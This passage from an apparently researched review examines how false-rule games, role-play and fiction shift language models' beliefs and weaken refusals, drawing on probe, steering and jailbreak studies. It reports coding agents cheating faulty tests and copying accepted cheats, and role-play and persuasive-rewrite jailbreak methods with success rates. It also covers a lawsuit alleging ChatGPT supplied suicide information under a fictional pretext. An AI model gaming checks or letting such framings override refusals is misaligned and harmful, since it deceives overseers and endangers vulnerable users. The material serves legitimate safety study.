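The source of the text also mattered, but only for one of two models. Liu and colleagues put harmful financial advice either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in a tool's results, then asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini's rate was 52.4% when the advice came from the assistant and 44.8% when it came from the tool. For Grok 4.1, the rates were 35.2% and 1.0%. Agents normally receive web pages as tool results, so a game on a web page may affect a model like Grok less than a game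 in the chat would.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers after false beliefs in question-and-answer form, while Grok 4.1 gave them to 12.5% of questions and Kimi K2.5 to 6.2%. The first three models were tested on only 32 answers per condition. A model that gave misaligned answers 9% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of giving none in 32, so the result rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not a modest one.

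All of these outcomes are chat answers. An agent that writes bad advice about diving has not taken any action, and section 2 described models that refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out in a browser. The rates of harmful answers could therefore be higher or lower than the rates at which agents take harmful actions.

### Longer contexts and changing opinions

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured choices of action, but they used arguments and books rather than the false examples other researchers used. They asked a model for its view, gave it something to discuss or read, and asked again. They also gave it tasks in which its choice of tool implied a view, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

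After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. Reading had smaller effects, with Grok 4 changing its stated view on 27.2% of political questions and its choice of action on 23.3%. Stated views tended to change early in a conversation, while actions kept changing as it went on. Asking a model for its opinion soon after a game could therefore miss a later change in behaviour.

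These numbers count a model that becomes more careful after hearing a good argument the same as one that becomes reckless, so they don't measure a loss of concern about harm. For the safety questions, the researchers paired a model that would answer a request with one that would refuse it, and either could change its view. Claude Sonnet 4 often refused, which made it more likely to convince its partner that a request was dangerous.

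Geng and colleagues also tried to find which part of a text changed a model's views. They hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question, but Grok 4's views still changed about as often after it read conservative books. They conclude that the books' overall framing mattered more than particular facts. Liu and colleagues similarly found that presentation made a difference. However, Geng and colleagues' test covered only ten topics and six texts, and it selected sentences by a computed measure of similarity, which can easily miss a relevant argument.

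Long sessions can change a model even when no one tries to persuade it of anything. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models during long coding sessions and found that some drifted from their usual way of talking and describing themselves. A single reminder largely restored it, but condensing the conversation into a summary did not do so reliably. The change was mostly in manner, not in willingness to do harm. It is still a reason to keep conversations the same length when comparing games with and without a false rule.

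### When the wrong answer is accepted

A puzzle like LayerX's also rewards the agent for wrong answers, unlike a list of false statements. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a close equivalent in ordinary work. Coding agents received problems with one faulty automatic test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test and told them to report the problem if they couldn't finish honestly. An agent that passed the faulty test was breaking a rule, unlike a player who says that 2 + 2 = 5.

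Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its agents cheated 4% of the time when they could see only honest work by their teammates, and 94% of the time when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests increased cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68, even when they had no cheat to copy.

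The agents seem to have taken the acceptance of their teammate's cheat as permission to copy it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Copying was still common, so permission can't be the whole explanation. Vaid points out that the teammate's code also showed the agents how to pass a test that they could not pass honestly.

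Vaid then tested whether seeing an accepted cheat affected agents' behaviour on a new problem. This is the closest any of this research comes to measuring spillover in an agent's actions. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the original conversation still being in the context. Even in long-running networks of 256 agents where cheating had spread on the first problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second.

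This experiment does not show that a false rule would lead an agent to do real harm, such as leaking a password or dismissing a smoke alarm. The agents generalised only a little, because the new problem was also a coding problem with a faulty test, and they had seen someone break the same rule that they later broke.

The results also differ greatly between models. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested seven models on similar problems, including one whose faulty test required 1900 to be a leap year. A scripted teammate either admitted to cheating and said everyone did it, described reporting the problem honestly, or stayed silent. Across all the models, the teammate's behaviour had only a small effect. Agents cheated 66.2%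 of the time after the admission, 62.9% after silence and 55.7% after the honest message.

DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for much of the difference. It cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3% after the admission and 45.0% after the honest message. Some agents justified their cheating by citing "the team norm", based on a single remark from a stranger. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time and never read the messages. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, although more than 90% of their agents read the teammate's message. Ozer and colleagues found that 86.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents and 67.8% of Kimi K3's had written the expected answer into their code before the message arrived, which helps explain why the message barely affected those two models. It doesn't explain why Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated almost every time, since only 3.3% of its agents had written in the answer before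 the message arrived.

Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that such resistance can depend on the circumstances. The first is a single case from *Emergence World* (2026), a simulated town, where a Claude agent committed no violations in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents but retaliated when it lived among agents that broke the rules. The second is from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), which reports that Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed a regulation with a small fine in 84% of trials, but in 52% after it learned that another agent had escaped the fine. With no fine or a larger one, it always obeyed. Each condition had only 25 trials.

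Models are also bad at picking up some local rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a model among simulated people who followed an arbitrary rule, such as leaving only by a certain door. Anyone who broke the rule received a red cross. The best model later completed its task without breaking the rule in only 55.3% of tests. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving a cross themselves, but learned little from seeing others receive one. The agents in LayerX's puzzle learned its false rule from direct experience, the more effective way, when their own correct answer failed.

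## What changes inside a model that plays by false rules?

If a puzzle says that 2 + 2 = 5 and a model answers 5, the model may have changed what it treats as true, or it may still distinguish the true sum from the false one and answer 5 because the puzzle calls for it. The answer is the same either way, so several research groups have looked at the activity inside models. They found that a false rule can reverse an internal signal that normally tracks truth, and another that tracks ethics. But a more carefully built measurement can still distinguish true from false, and models that comply with harmful requests often carry an internal signal that the request is harmful.

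### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the layer updates using the tokens that came before. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

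Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. To find the weights, researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and adjust the probe, but not the model, until the true ones score above zero and the false ones below. In the most common type of probe, a score s corresponds to an estimated probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) that a statement is true, so a score of 3 means 95% and a score of −2 means 12%.

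A model's weights define a direction in the space of its possible activations, and true statements lie further along it than false ones. Researchers can steer a model by pushing its activations along such a direction, then see how its behaviour changes.

A probe cannot show that the model uses the information, and it does not necessarily detect truth. It picks up whatever separates the two groups of examples, so if all the true statements were about chemistry and all the false ones about history, it might only detect whether a statement is about chemistry.

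### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a probe with a children's game. The team, at Google DeepMind, mostly used Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes/no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" was correct as often as "no" and a probe could not succeed just by detecting one of the words. They gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. The probe therefore classified answers the researchers supplied rather than ones Gemma chose. The researchers fitted the probe on 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

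With nothing else in the context, the probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones. The researchers then put a short scripted conversation before each question. In the script, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of the real answer to every question. The model's scripted replies gave two false answers, one of them that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone made the probe's separation much weaker. After the two examples, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones.

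When a user asked Gemma to play opposite day, Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Each question had only two possible answers, so Gemma gave the false one 88.2% of the time, as the user had asked. It followed the rule less consistently on questions about itself, such as whether it was a large language model, where accuracy fell from 90.0% to 26.7%.

To summarise the probe's readings, Lampinen and colleagues used a margin score. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences:

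margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is its true answer and aᵢ⁻ is its false one. The following example uses two questions and invented scores.

| Question | When asked | True answer's score | False answer's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound cross a vacuum? | Before the game | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Does ice float on water? | Before the game | 2 | −2 | 4 |
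| Can sound cross a vacuum? | During the game | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Does ice float on water? | During the game | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The margin is 5 + 4 = 9 before the game and −3 − 3 = −6 during it. A negative margin means the probe still separates the answers but ranks them backwards. A margin near zero is harder to interpret, because the probe may have lost the signal or only some of the questions may have flipped.

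The researchers also fitted a probe to yes/no questions about ethics, and its margin turned negative during the game too. Both margins also turned negative in Qwen3 14B, though the results were noisier because that model made more mistakes to begin with.

### Truth, or the answer the game calls for

Lampinen and colleagues suggest a less dramatic explanation for the ethics result than the one LayerX's theory seems to offer, that a game of wrong answers turns bad into good inside the model. Training encourages models to give true and ethical answers, so in an ordinary conversation the true answer is also the one the situation calls for. Fitting a probe only on ordinary conversations can't show which of the two the probe detects. If it detects the called-for answer, its readings would flip on opposite day even if the model's information about truth had not changed.

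They therefore refitted the truth probe with opposite-day versions of the questions among its examples. The true answer was now right in some examples and wrong by the rules of the game in others, so the probe could fit both only by using a signal that tracked truth. The refitted probe did fit both, which means Gemma's activations still distinguished true from false while it played.

The paper describes this refit only for factual questions, so it is unknown whether Gemma also kept a stable signal for ethics beneath the one that flipped. Either way, the flip isn't evidence of spillover, because the user had asked for opposite answers to every question, and an unethical answer to an ethics question was correct under the game's rules.

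*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead when the true answer is also the one the game calls for. In this experiment, the prompt states a secret number, either 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The secret number and the answer the game calls for always match with allies and always differ with rivals, so a probe fitted only on conversations with allies would be the same whichever of the two the researcher used to label the examples.

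Researchers usually measure such a probe by the chance that it gives a higher score to a random case where the number is 1 than to one where it is 0. Guessing gives 0.5. If the probe's result for truth among rivals is A, its result for the called-for answer must be 1 − A.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B on a game until the model lied to rivals every time. The probe fitted on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, which means its readings were almost perfectly reversed. A probe fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or forget the truth.

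The second probe also had about twice as many examples, which may explain some of the improvement. Because the prompt states the secret number, the probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than anything like a judgement about what is true. Probes fitted on allies also don't always flip. In two other trained models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

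Jayabahu fitted two probes for Llama 3.1 8B using different versions of the instructions. Both scored perfectly on a set of new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals instead of allies, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A perfect score in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work once the rules change.

### Long conversations, roles and stories

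Lampinen and colleagues next used the refitted truth probe on longer conversations in which a model plays a role. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Other models or people had written the scripts, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if Gemma had written the model's side.

The probe's readings for general facts stayed roughly the same, and Gemma still answered 95.0% of those questions correctly after either conversation. The readings for questions on the conversation's topic flipped. Gemma's accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero after the chakra conversation, and its accuracy on consciousness questions fell from 86.4% to 36.4% after the consciousness conversation. The probe's readings changed in a similar way when Gemma itself took part in a conversation about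 consciousness.

These results suggest that playing a role doesn't disrupt a model's factual knowledge in general. In the game where fire heals, the model would probably retain the knowledge that sound can't cross a vacuum. But this offers limited reassurance when a user's sleeve is on fire, because the emergency involves the one subject the game's rule is false about.

The refitted probe's readings flipped when the model played a role, even though the probe still worked on opposite day. This could mean that something deeper had changed, but the role may also have called for a new kind of answer, the one the character would give, which the opposite-day examples did not cover. A scripted argument between two copies of a model supports the second explanation. One copy claimed to be conscious and the other denied it, and Gemma's readings switched with each speaker's turn, which would not happen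 if its beliefs had changed lastingly.

The effect of the chakra conversation was also partly reversible. When the researchers added an exchange in which the user said the model was under evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers, the readings on chakras moved much of the way back. The separation between true and false general facts weakened after this exchange, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of questions about those facts correctly.

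Openly fictional stories had much less effect than roles. After the model wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. These were only two stories, both scripted. Storytelling and role-play may also not be fully separate inside a model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that some of the internal features that move a model between its assistant manner and storytelling also move it between that manner and role-play. A text adventure has elements of both, since it is openly fictional but the agent may speak as a character.

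Larger versions of Gemma 3 shifted more. The 12-billion-parameter version changed somewhat less than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version hardly changed, perhaps because it follows long conversations less well. Current agents run on much more capable models, so they might shift further, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) cites several studies in which truth probes shifted with the premises and instructions in the context. But Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They had models play historical figures and probed false statements each figure would have believed, such as Darwin's likely belief that light travels through an invisible substance called ether. Given a description of the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that person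 every time, but its truth readings changed little. False statements the character would have believed did score as less false than similar statements the character would have rejected. Emergent misalignment from training moved the readings much further.

Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues placed the answers in the model's reply. This difference is probably not the explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's reply. A more likely reason is that in Lampinen's scripts the model repeatedly made false claims about the topic of the test questions, while the character descriptions mostly identified the person. If so, a game in which the agent keeps saying that fire heals should affect it more than a game in which it is only told the rule.

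### Whether these signals affect the answer

Lampinen and colleagues measured the activations after the answer was in the text, so those activations can't have caused the answer. They also don't know what mechanism produces the shifts. In a separate experiment, they steered Gemma just before it answered, along a direction that normally made it say "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it say "no" more often, while after the consciousness conversation it worked as usual. An intervention that makes a model safer in a fresh chat could therefore make it less safe in the middle of a game.

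Older research gives more direct evidence about how false examples change an answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave small language models up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as labelling sentences as positive or negative, with every label wrong in a consistent way. They then converted the activations at each layer into the answer the model would have output if it had stopped there.

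In the early layers, models did about as well after wrong examples as after right ones. At what the researchers call a critical layer, the results diverged, and accuracy after wrong examples declined over the remaining layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the results diverged between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every task. Its average accuracy was 65.5% with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. When the researchers switched off every layer after the 16th, accuracy with wrong examples rose to 47.7%.

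The researchers traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the text. Some heads in the later layers attended to similar earlier examples and copied their wrong labels. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between the model's performance with wrong examples and with correct ones, while removing five random heads had almost no effect. So these heads caused some of the wrong answers, which a probe alone could not have shown.

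This fits the idea that a model can work out much of the right answer before the false pattern overrides it. But with its later layers switched off, GPT-J was still much less accurate than it was with correct examples, so the copying doesn't explain everything. The models are also small and old, and sorting sentences involves no harm, so a current agent playing a game may not work the same way.

### Whether a complying model still registers harm

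For safety, whether an agent still recognises a dangerous request matters more than whether it keeps track of arithmetic. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether recognising harm and refusing are the same thing inside a model. They recorded activations at the end of the user's request and again after the few fixed formatting tokens that follow it, just before the model's reply.

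At the end of the request, the model's activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. Activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept were similar to those for harmful requests that it refused. Just before the reply, the activations clustered by whether the model would accept or refuse, so those for harmful requests it was about to accept were similar to those for harmless requests.

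*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* considers the objection to this reading that the activations before the reply may also represent harmfulness, and that the model may accept some harmful requests because it has misjudged them. To test this, the researchers steered models along a "harmfulness" direction taken from the end of the request and a "refusal" direction taken from just before the reply. Adding either direction to the model's activations during a harmless request could make the model refuse it.

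Zhao and colleagues then asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. This separates the two directions because "No", which sounds like a refusal, here means that the request is safe. In one example, the request is for help making a cake, and the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". The refusal direction can therefore make a model refuse a harmless request without making it judge the request to be harmful.

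Zhao and colleagues also looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal.

If an agent in a game complied with a harmful request while its harmfulness signal stayed high, it would be less likely to have missed the harm. But a request to burn down an imaginary castle might raise the signal too, so it can't be used to tell whether the agent knew the harm was real and gave it less weight, or mistakenly thought it was only part of the game. The word "harm" in a model's written reasoning has the same limitation.

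The effect inside the model also depends on the kind of disguise. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Rewording the request lowered the harmfulness signal instead, and disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. LayerX's puzzle could resemble any of these, because it had a fictional setting but its last step also looked like a routine request to fetch some text.

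The harmfulness signal often returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly after requests that used personas or rewording but only weakly after those that used code. The refusal signal also returned, but apparently too late to stop an answer the model had already begun. This suggests that a model can fail to recognise harm in a request and then recognise it in its own answer. An agent might recognise the harm only after it has opened the private page, but before it has sent anything.

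Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the two signals would rise together. On Llama, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it to 15.7%, but the model then refused 23.9% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 3.5% under the new method. The comparison suggests that some jailbreaks succeed because the link between recognising harm and refusing is weak, not just because the model misses the harm.

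The harmfulness signal is less reliable when a request is framed unusually, as it would be in a game. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked Zhao's results on 15 open models. They confirmed that the signal at the end of the request is mostly independent of the model's decision to refuse. They then reworded requests so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. The models typically refused 32% of the harmful requests, while Zhao's method, set to raise as many false alarms as the models' own refusals, caught only 23%.

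A simple word-count classifier ranked the requests better than Zhao's method in every model, without using the model's activations. Adding a persuasive justification to a harmful request weakened the harmfulness signal in all 15 models. A signal taken just before the reply detected 44% of the harmful requests, but it largely followed the model's own decision, so it would be a poor independent check on an agent that had been persuaded to comply.

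A low harmfulness reading during a game could therefore mean either that the agent didn't recognise the harm or that the framing confused the probe. A high reading would be more informative, especially if the probe gave low readings for harmless moves in the same game. None of these three papers tested a game with false rules. Researchers could test one by taking the reading when the user mentions a burning sleeve, once after a game in which fire heals and once after a game in which it burns.

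### Drifting away from the assistant

A game might also weaken an agent's guardrails by changing which character the model plays, regardless of the game's rules about fire or arithmetic. Companies train their models to behave as a helpful and harmless assistant, but the models can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal measure of how far a model has moved from its usual assistant character.

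Researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's activations for each role, then subtracted the average across roles from the average when the model answered as itself. They call the resulting direction the assistant axis. A model scores high on this axis when it acts as its usual self and low when it is absorbed in a role.

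The researchers then used other AI models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions about AI. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, and requests for a specific, limited task tended to keep it near the usual position.

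On this evidence, a plain arithmetic puzzle should cause little drift because it is a limited task, while a game that has the agent speak as a wizard should cause more. Long sessions may be different, since *ContextEcho* found changes in manner during long coding work, in models with and without extra reasoning.

Drift made harmful answers only moderately more likely. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, measured its position on the axis, then asked a harmful question. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

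To test whether drift was a cause, the researchers limited it directly, with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the assistant axis, h·v is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the model's position is 2, the formula adds 3v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing. The researchers applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

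Capping cut harmful answers to prompts that assigned a harmful persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the model's position and its behaviour changed too. The reduction may be smaller on new prompts, since the researchers chose the best settings using results on these persona prompts. Capping also left many harmful answers, so drift can't be the only cause. None of the three models was a leading one even at the time, and none used extended reasoning.

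One of their conversations suggests what might happen when a game ends. Qwen first played a criminal information broker and answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary practical questions, and Qwen's position on the axis returned to its normal range without capping. When the researchers reran the next harmful request several times, Qwen refused it in half of the runs.

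## When does a story or a role weaken a model's refusals?

In 2026 tests on two of Anthropic's models, stock role-play prompts almost never produced harmful answers. Writing a new justification for the same request, such as a story or a role, still sometimes got harmful answers, and on a third Anthropic model it worked about one time in thirteen. In experiments on smaller models, the character the model played made less difference than the surrounding scenario and the instructions for the answer. None of these experiments included a false rule, such as fire that heals. But a game with false rules is a kind of fiction, so some of the effect that LayerX attributed to false arithmetic could have come from the fiction.

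### Why fiction is hard to police

Most people who ask for a villain, a crime plot or a violent game want only the fiction. A novelist may need a poisoner who sounds knowledgeable, and a model that refuses to write him fails the novelist without protecting anyone. But the scene doesn't need a working recipe, which a reader could follow as easily as one in a manual. A guardrail therefore has to take into account what someone could do with the answer, as well as whether the request is fiction. Sometimes it also has to take into account who is asking, since a bleak story that most readers would enjoy could hurt someone in a crisis.

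Actions are easier to judge than words in one respect, because a story can change what an agent's words mean but not what its tools are connected to. A story about an employee who deletes the company's files harms nobody, but an agent that deletes a company's files while playing that employee destroys real data.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models behave. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version prohibited sexual content involving minors and restricted information hazards (information that could help someone cause harm). A model could still transform restricted material that the user supplied, for example by translating it. Both categories depend on what the text contains, so on a plain reading a working recipe for poison stays restricted when a character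 recites it. Some rules may have changed since that version.

That version also ranked the sources of instructions. OpenAI's platform rules came first, then the developer's instructions, the user's, the default guidelines and finally untrusted text, such as a web page the model reads. Under this ranking, a user can set a rule that fire heals in a game but can't use the game to switch off a platform rule, and a page like LayerX's has no authority of its own. LayerX's result with Atlas suggests that OpenAI's agent didn't always follow the ranking.

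### How often fiction and role-play work

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. The impersonation and fiction family has three branches. In role play, the model acts as a particular person or an unrestricted AI. Fictional framing puts the request in a story, joke or imagined scene. Benign context framing makes the request look low-risk, for example by presenting it as research or a game. The paper puts false facts in a different family, data poisoning, along with requests that become more harmful in small steps. LayerX's puzzle would belong to both families.

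To see which techniques people use, the researchers gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva, a small Italian and English model with 7 billion parameters. The students had nine tasks, including getting biased or harmful answers and making the model reveal a hidden word. They succeeded in 185 of their 1,364 conversations.

Students used techniques from the impersonation and fiction family in 51.0% of their conversations with Minerva, more than any other family. They succeeded in 15.1% of those conversations, compared with 6.4% of the ones where they used no technique. The success rate with data poisoning was slightly higher, at 17.2%. But most conversations combined several techniques, so the 15.1% doesn't measure the effect of fiction alone. Much of the role play also had little to do with stories. Students used role play 331 times in combined attacks, and in 240 of those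 they asked Minerva to play another AI. Benign context framing was the only technique that was part of a successful attack on every task.

Minerva is far weaker than a current assistant, so its success rates are weak evidence about today's products. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three much stronger models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco used automated attacks to seek answers to 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

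| Type of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewrites guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row combines six templates, some of which only encode or split up the text. Even if every success had come from the role-play template, that template would have worked on 1.0% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5.

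The persuasive rewrites could use role-play, a hypothetical or an appeal to authority, and Franco gives no separate rates for each, so the 7.63% for Fable 5.1 is not a rate for fiction alone. Fable 5.1 tended to comply when the request had a plausible professional or creative purpose, such as a compliance team modelling fraud or a novelist writing a violent scene. Across the two kinds of rewriting, 27.6% of attempts to get violent or gory content from it succeeded. This category may be especially hard to score, because a judge has to decide whether a gruesome scene counts as a harmful answer.

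Attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 than against the older Fable 5. Fable 5 left more requests unanswered, but that does not fully explain the difference. Among the persuasive rewrites that received a reply, 9.50% succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 0.69% against Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the difference.

In a small sample of Fable 5.1's answers to persuasive rewrites, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or a stated educational purpose and then supplied the harmful material anyway. In one, the model wrote that helping would be emotional abuse, then listed the manipulative tactics as things to recognise. The model had evidently seen that the request was harmful, but it may have discounted the harm or treated a list of warning signs as safe.

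### Why a role or a story might weaken refusals

A role may weaken a model's refusals because the model is playing a character who wouldn't refuse. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, compares a chatbot to an improvising actor, who discovers the part as the scene goes on. On this account, a model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one at the start, and each new message makes some of them more likely. If refusing harmful requests is part of the helpful assistant character, a prompt that makes a gangster character more likely also makes a refusal less likely.

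A story might instead lower the apparent stakes. The model may treat a dangerous question as serious when a real person asks it, but assume that nobody will get hurt when a character asks it. If the person behind the character then uses the answer, the model has misjudged the stakes.

A story or role may also weaken refusals by making a request look unlike the ones the model learned to refuse. Safety training can't include every way of asking for something dangerous, and a request halfway through a heist story may not resemble any of its examples. A related explanation is that following instructions conflicts with refusing harm. Afonin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for false examples.

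Franco's results favour the explanation based on training. Companies have had years to train their models on well-known role-play templates, which now rarely work, while new rewrites of the same requests work more often. If playing a role were enough to weaken a refusal, the old templates should still work. The comparison isn't perfect, because the attacking model tailored each rewrite to its request, while the templates were the same for every request.

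The activation capping experiment in section 4 supports the character explanation, because models gave fewer harmful answers when held near their usual assistant character. By contrast, openly fictional stories had little effect when Lampinen and colleagues measured how a model internally represents truth.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, separated the parts of a role-play prompt to see which mattered. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, giving them harmful requests either alone or inside one of four role-plays that presented the task as professional work, such as military intelligence or historical research. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the test set. With role-play, the average refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

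The researchers first checked whether the models still registered the harm. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and measured the average difference between the two in the model's activations. They then compared this difference with and without the role-play:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the difference without role-play and δ is the difference with it. A score of 1 means the role-play left the difference at full strength in its original direction, and a score near 0 means almost none of it remained.

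In three of the models, when the role-play prevented a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 while the model read the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the formatting tokens just before the reply. When the models refused despite the role-play, the score before the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The models therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but little of that distinction remained when they began to answer.

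The role-play therefore probably didn't work by hiding the harm from the model. This is evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation, in which the model doesn't recognise a dangerous request in an unfamiliar setting. The result is still consistent with a narrower version, in which the model recognises the danger but hasn't learned to refuse in that setting. Like the harmfulness signal in section 4, the result provides little evidence about stakes.

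Chowdhury and colleagues also showed that models' activations before the reply affect whether they refuse. When the researchers shifted those activations back towards their pattern for plain requests, the models began refusing again, and in some settings they refused every time. The researchers chose these settings using the same requests they used for testing, so the effect on new requests may be smaller.

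Next, they divided each role-play into the character, the scenario, and the instructions about the task and answer format, and tried every combination. When the prompt had the scenario but no character, adding the instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 53.7 percentage points. When it had the instructions but no character, adding the scenario raised the rate by 38.4 points. Adding the character to a prompt that already had both raised it by only 12.4 points.

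The character contributed least, which is some evidence against the idea that the model complies because it has taken on another identity. The large effect of the instructions is consistent with a conflict between following instructions and refusing harm. But the character was added to prompts that already produced many harmful answers, so it had less room to increase them. The characters were also sober professionals, and a gangster or a demon might have had more effect.

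Chowdhury and colleagues traced much of the scenario's effect in Llama 3.1 8B to three attention heads. When they replaced the output of these heads with their output from a prompt without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. They then tested whether the heads distinguished acting out an activity from analysing it, which would have supported the character explanation. The result was inconclusive because swapping between two wordings of the instruction to analyse also changed the answers.

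None of these experiments varied whether the model believed a real person could be hurt, so the stakes explanation is the least tested of the group.

### A lawsuit and a robot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, his parents allege that ChatGPT offered to help with his questions about suicide if they were for a piece of writing, while adding that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. They allege that when he asked for something more specific, it at first resisted and gave him crisis resources, but answered the question after he said he was building a character.

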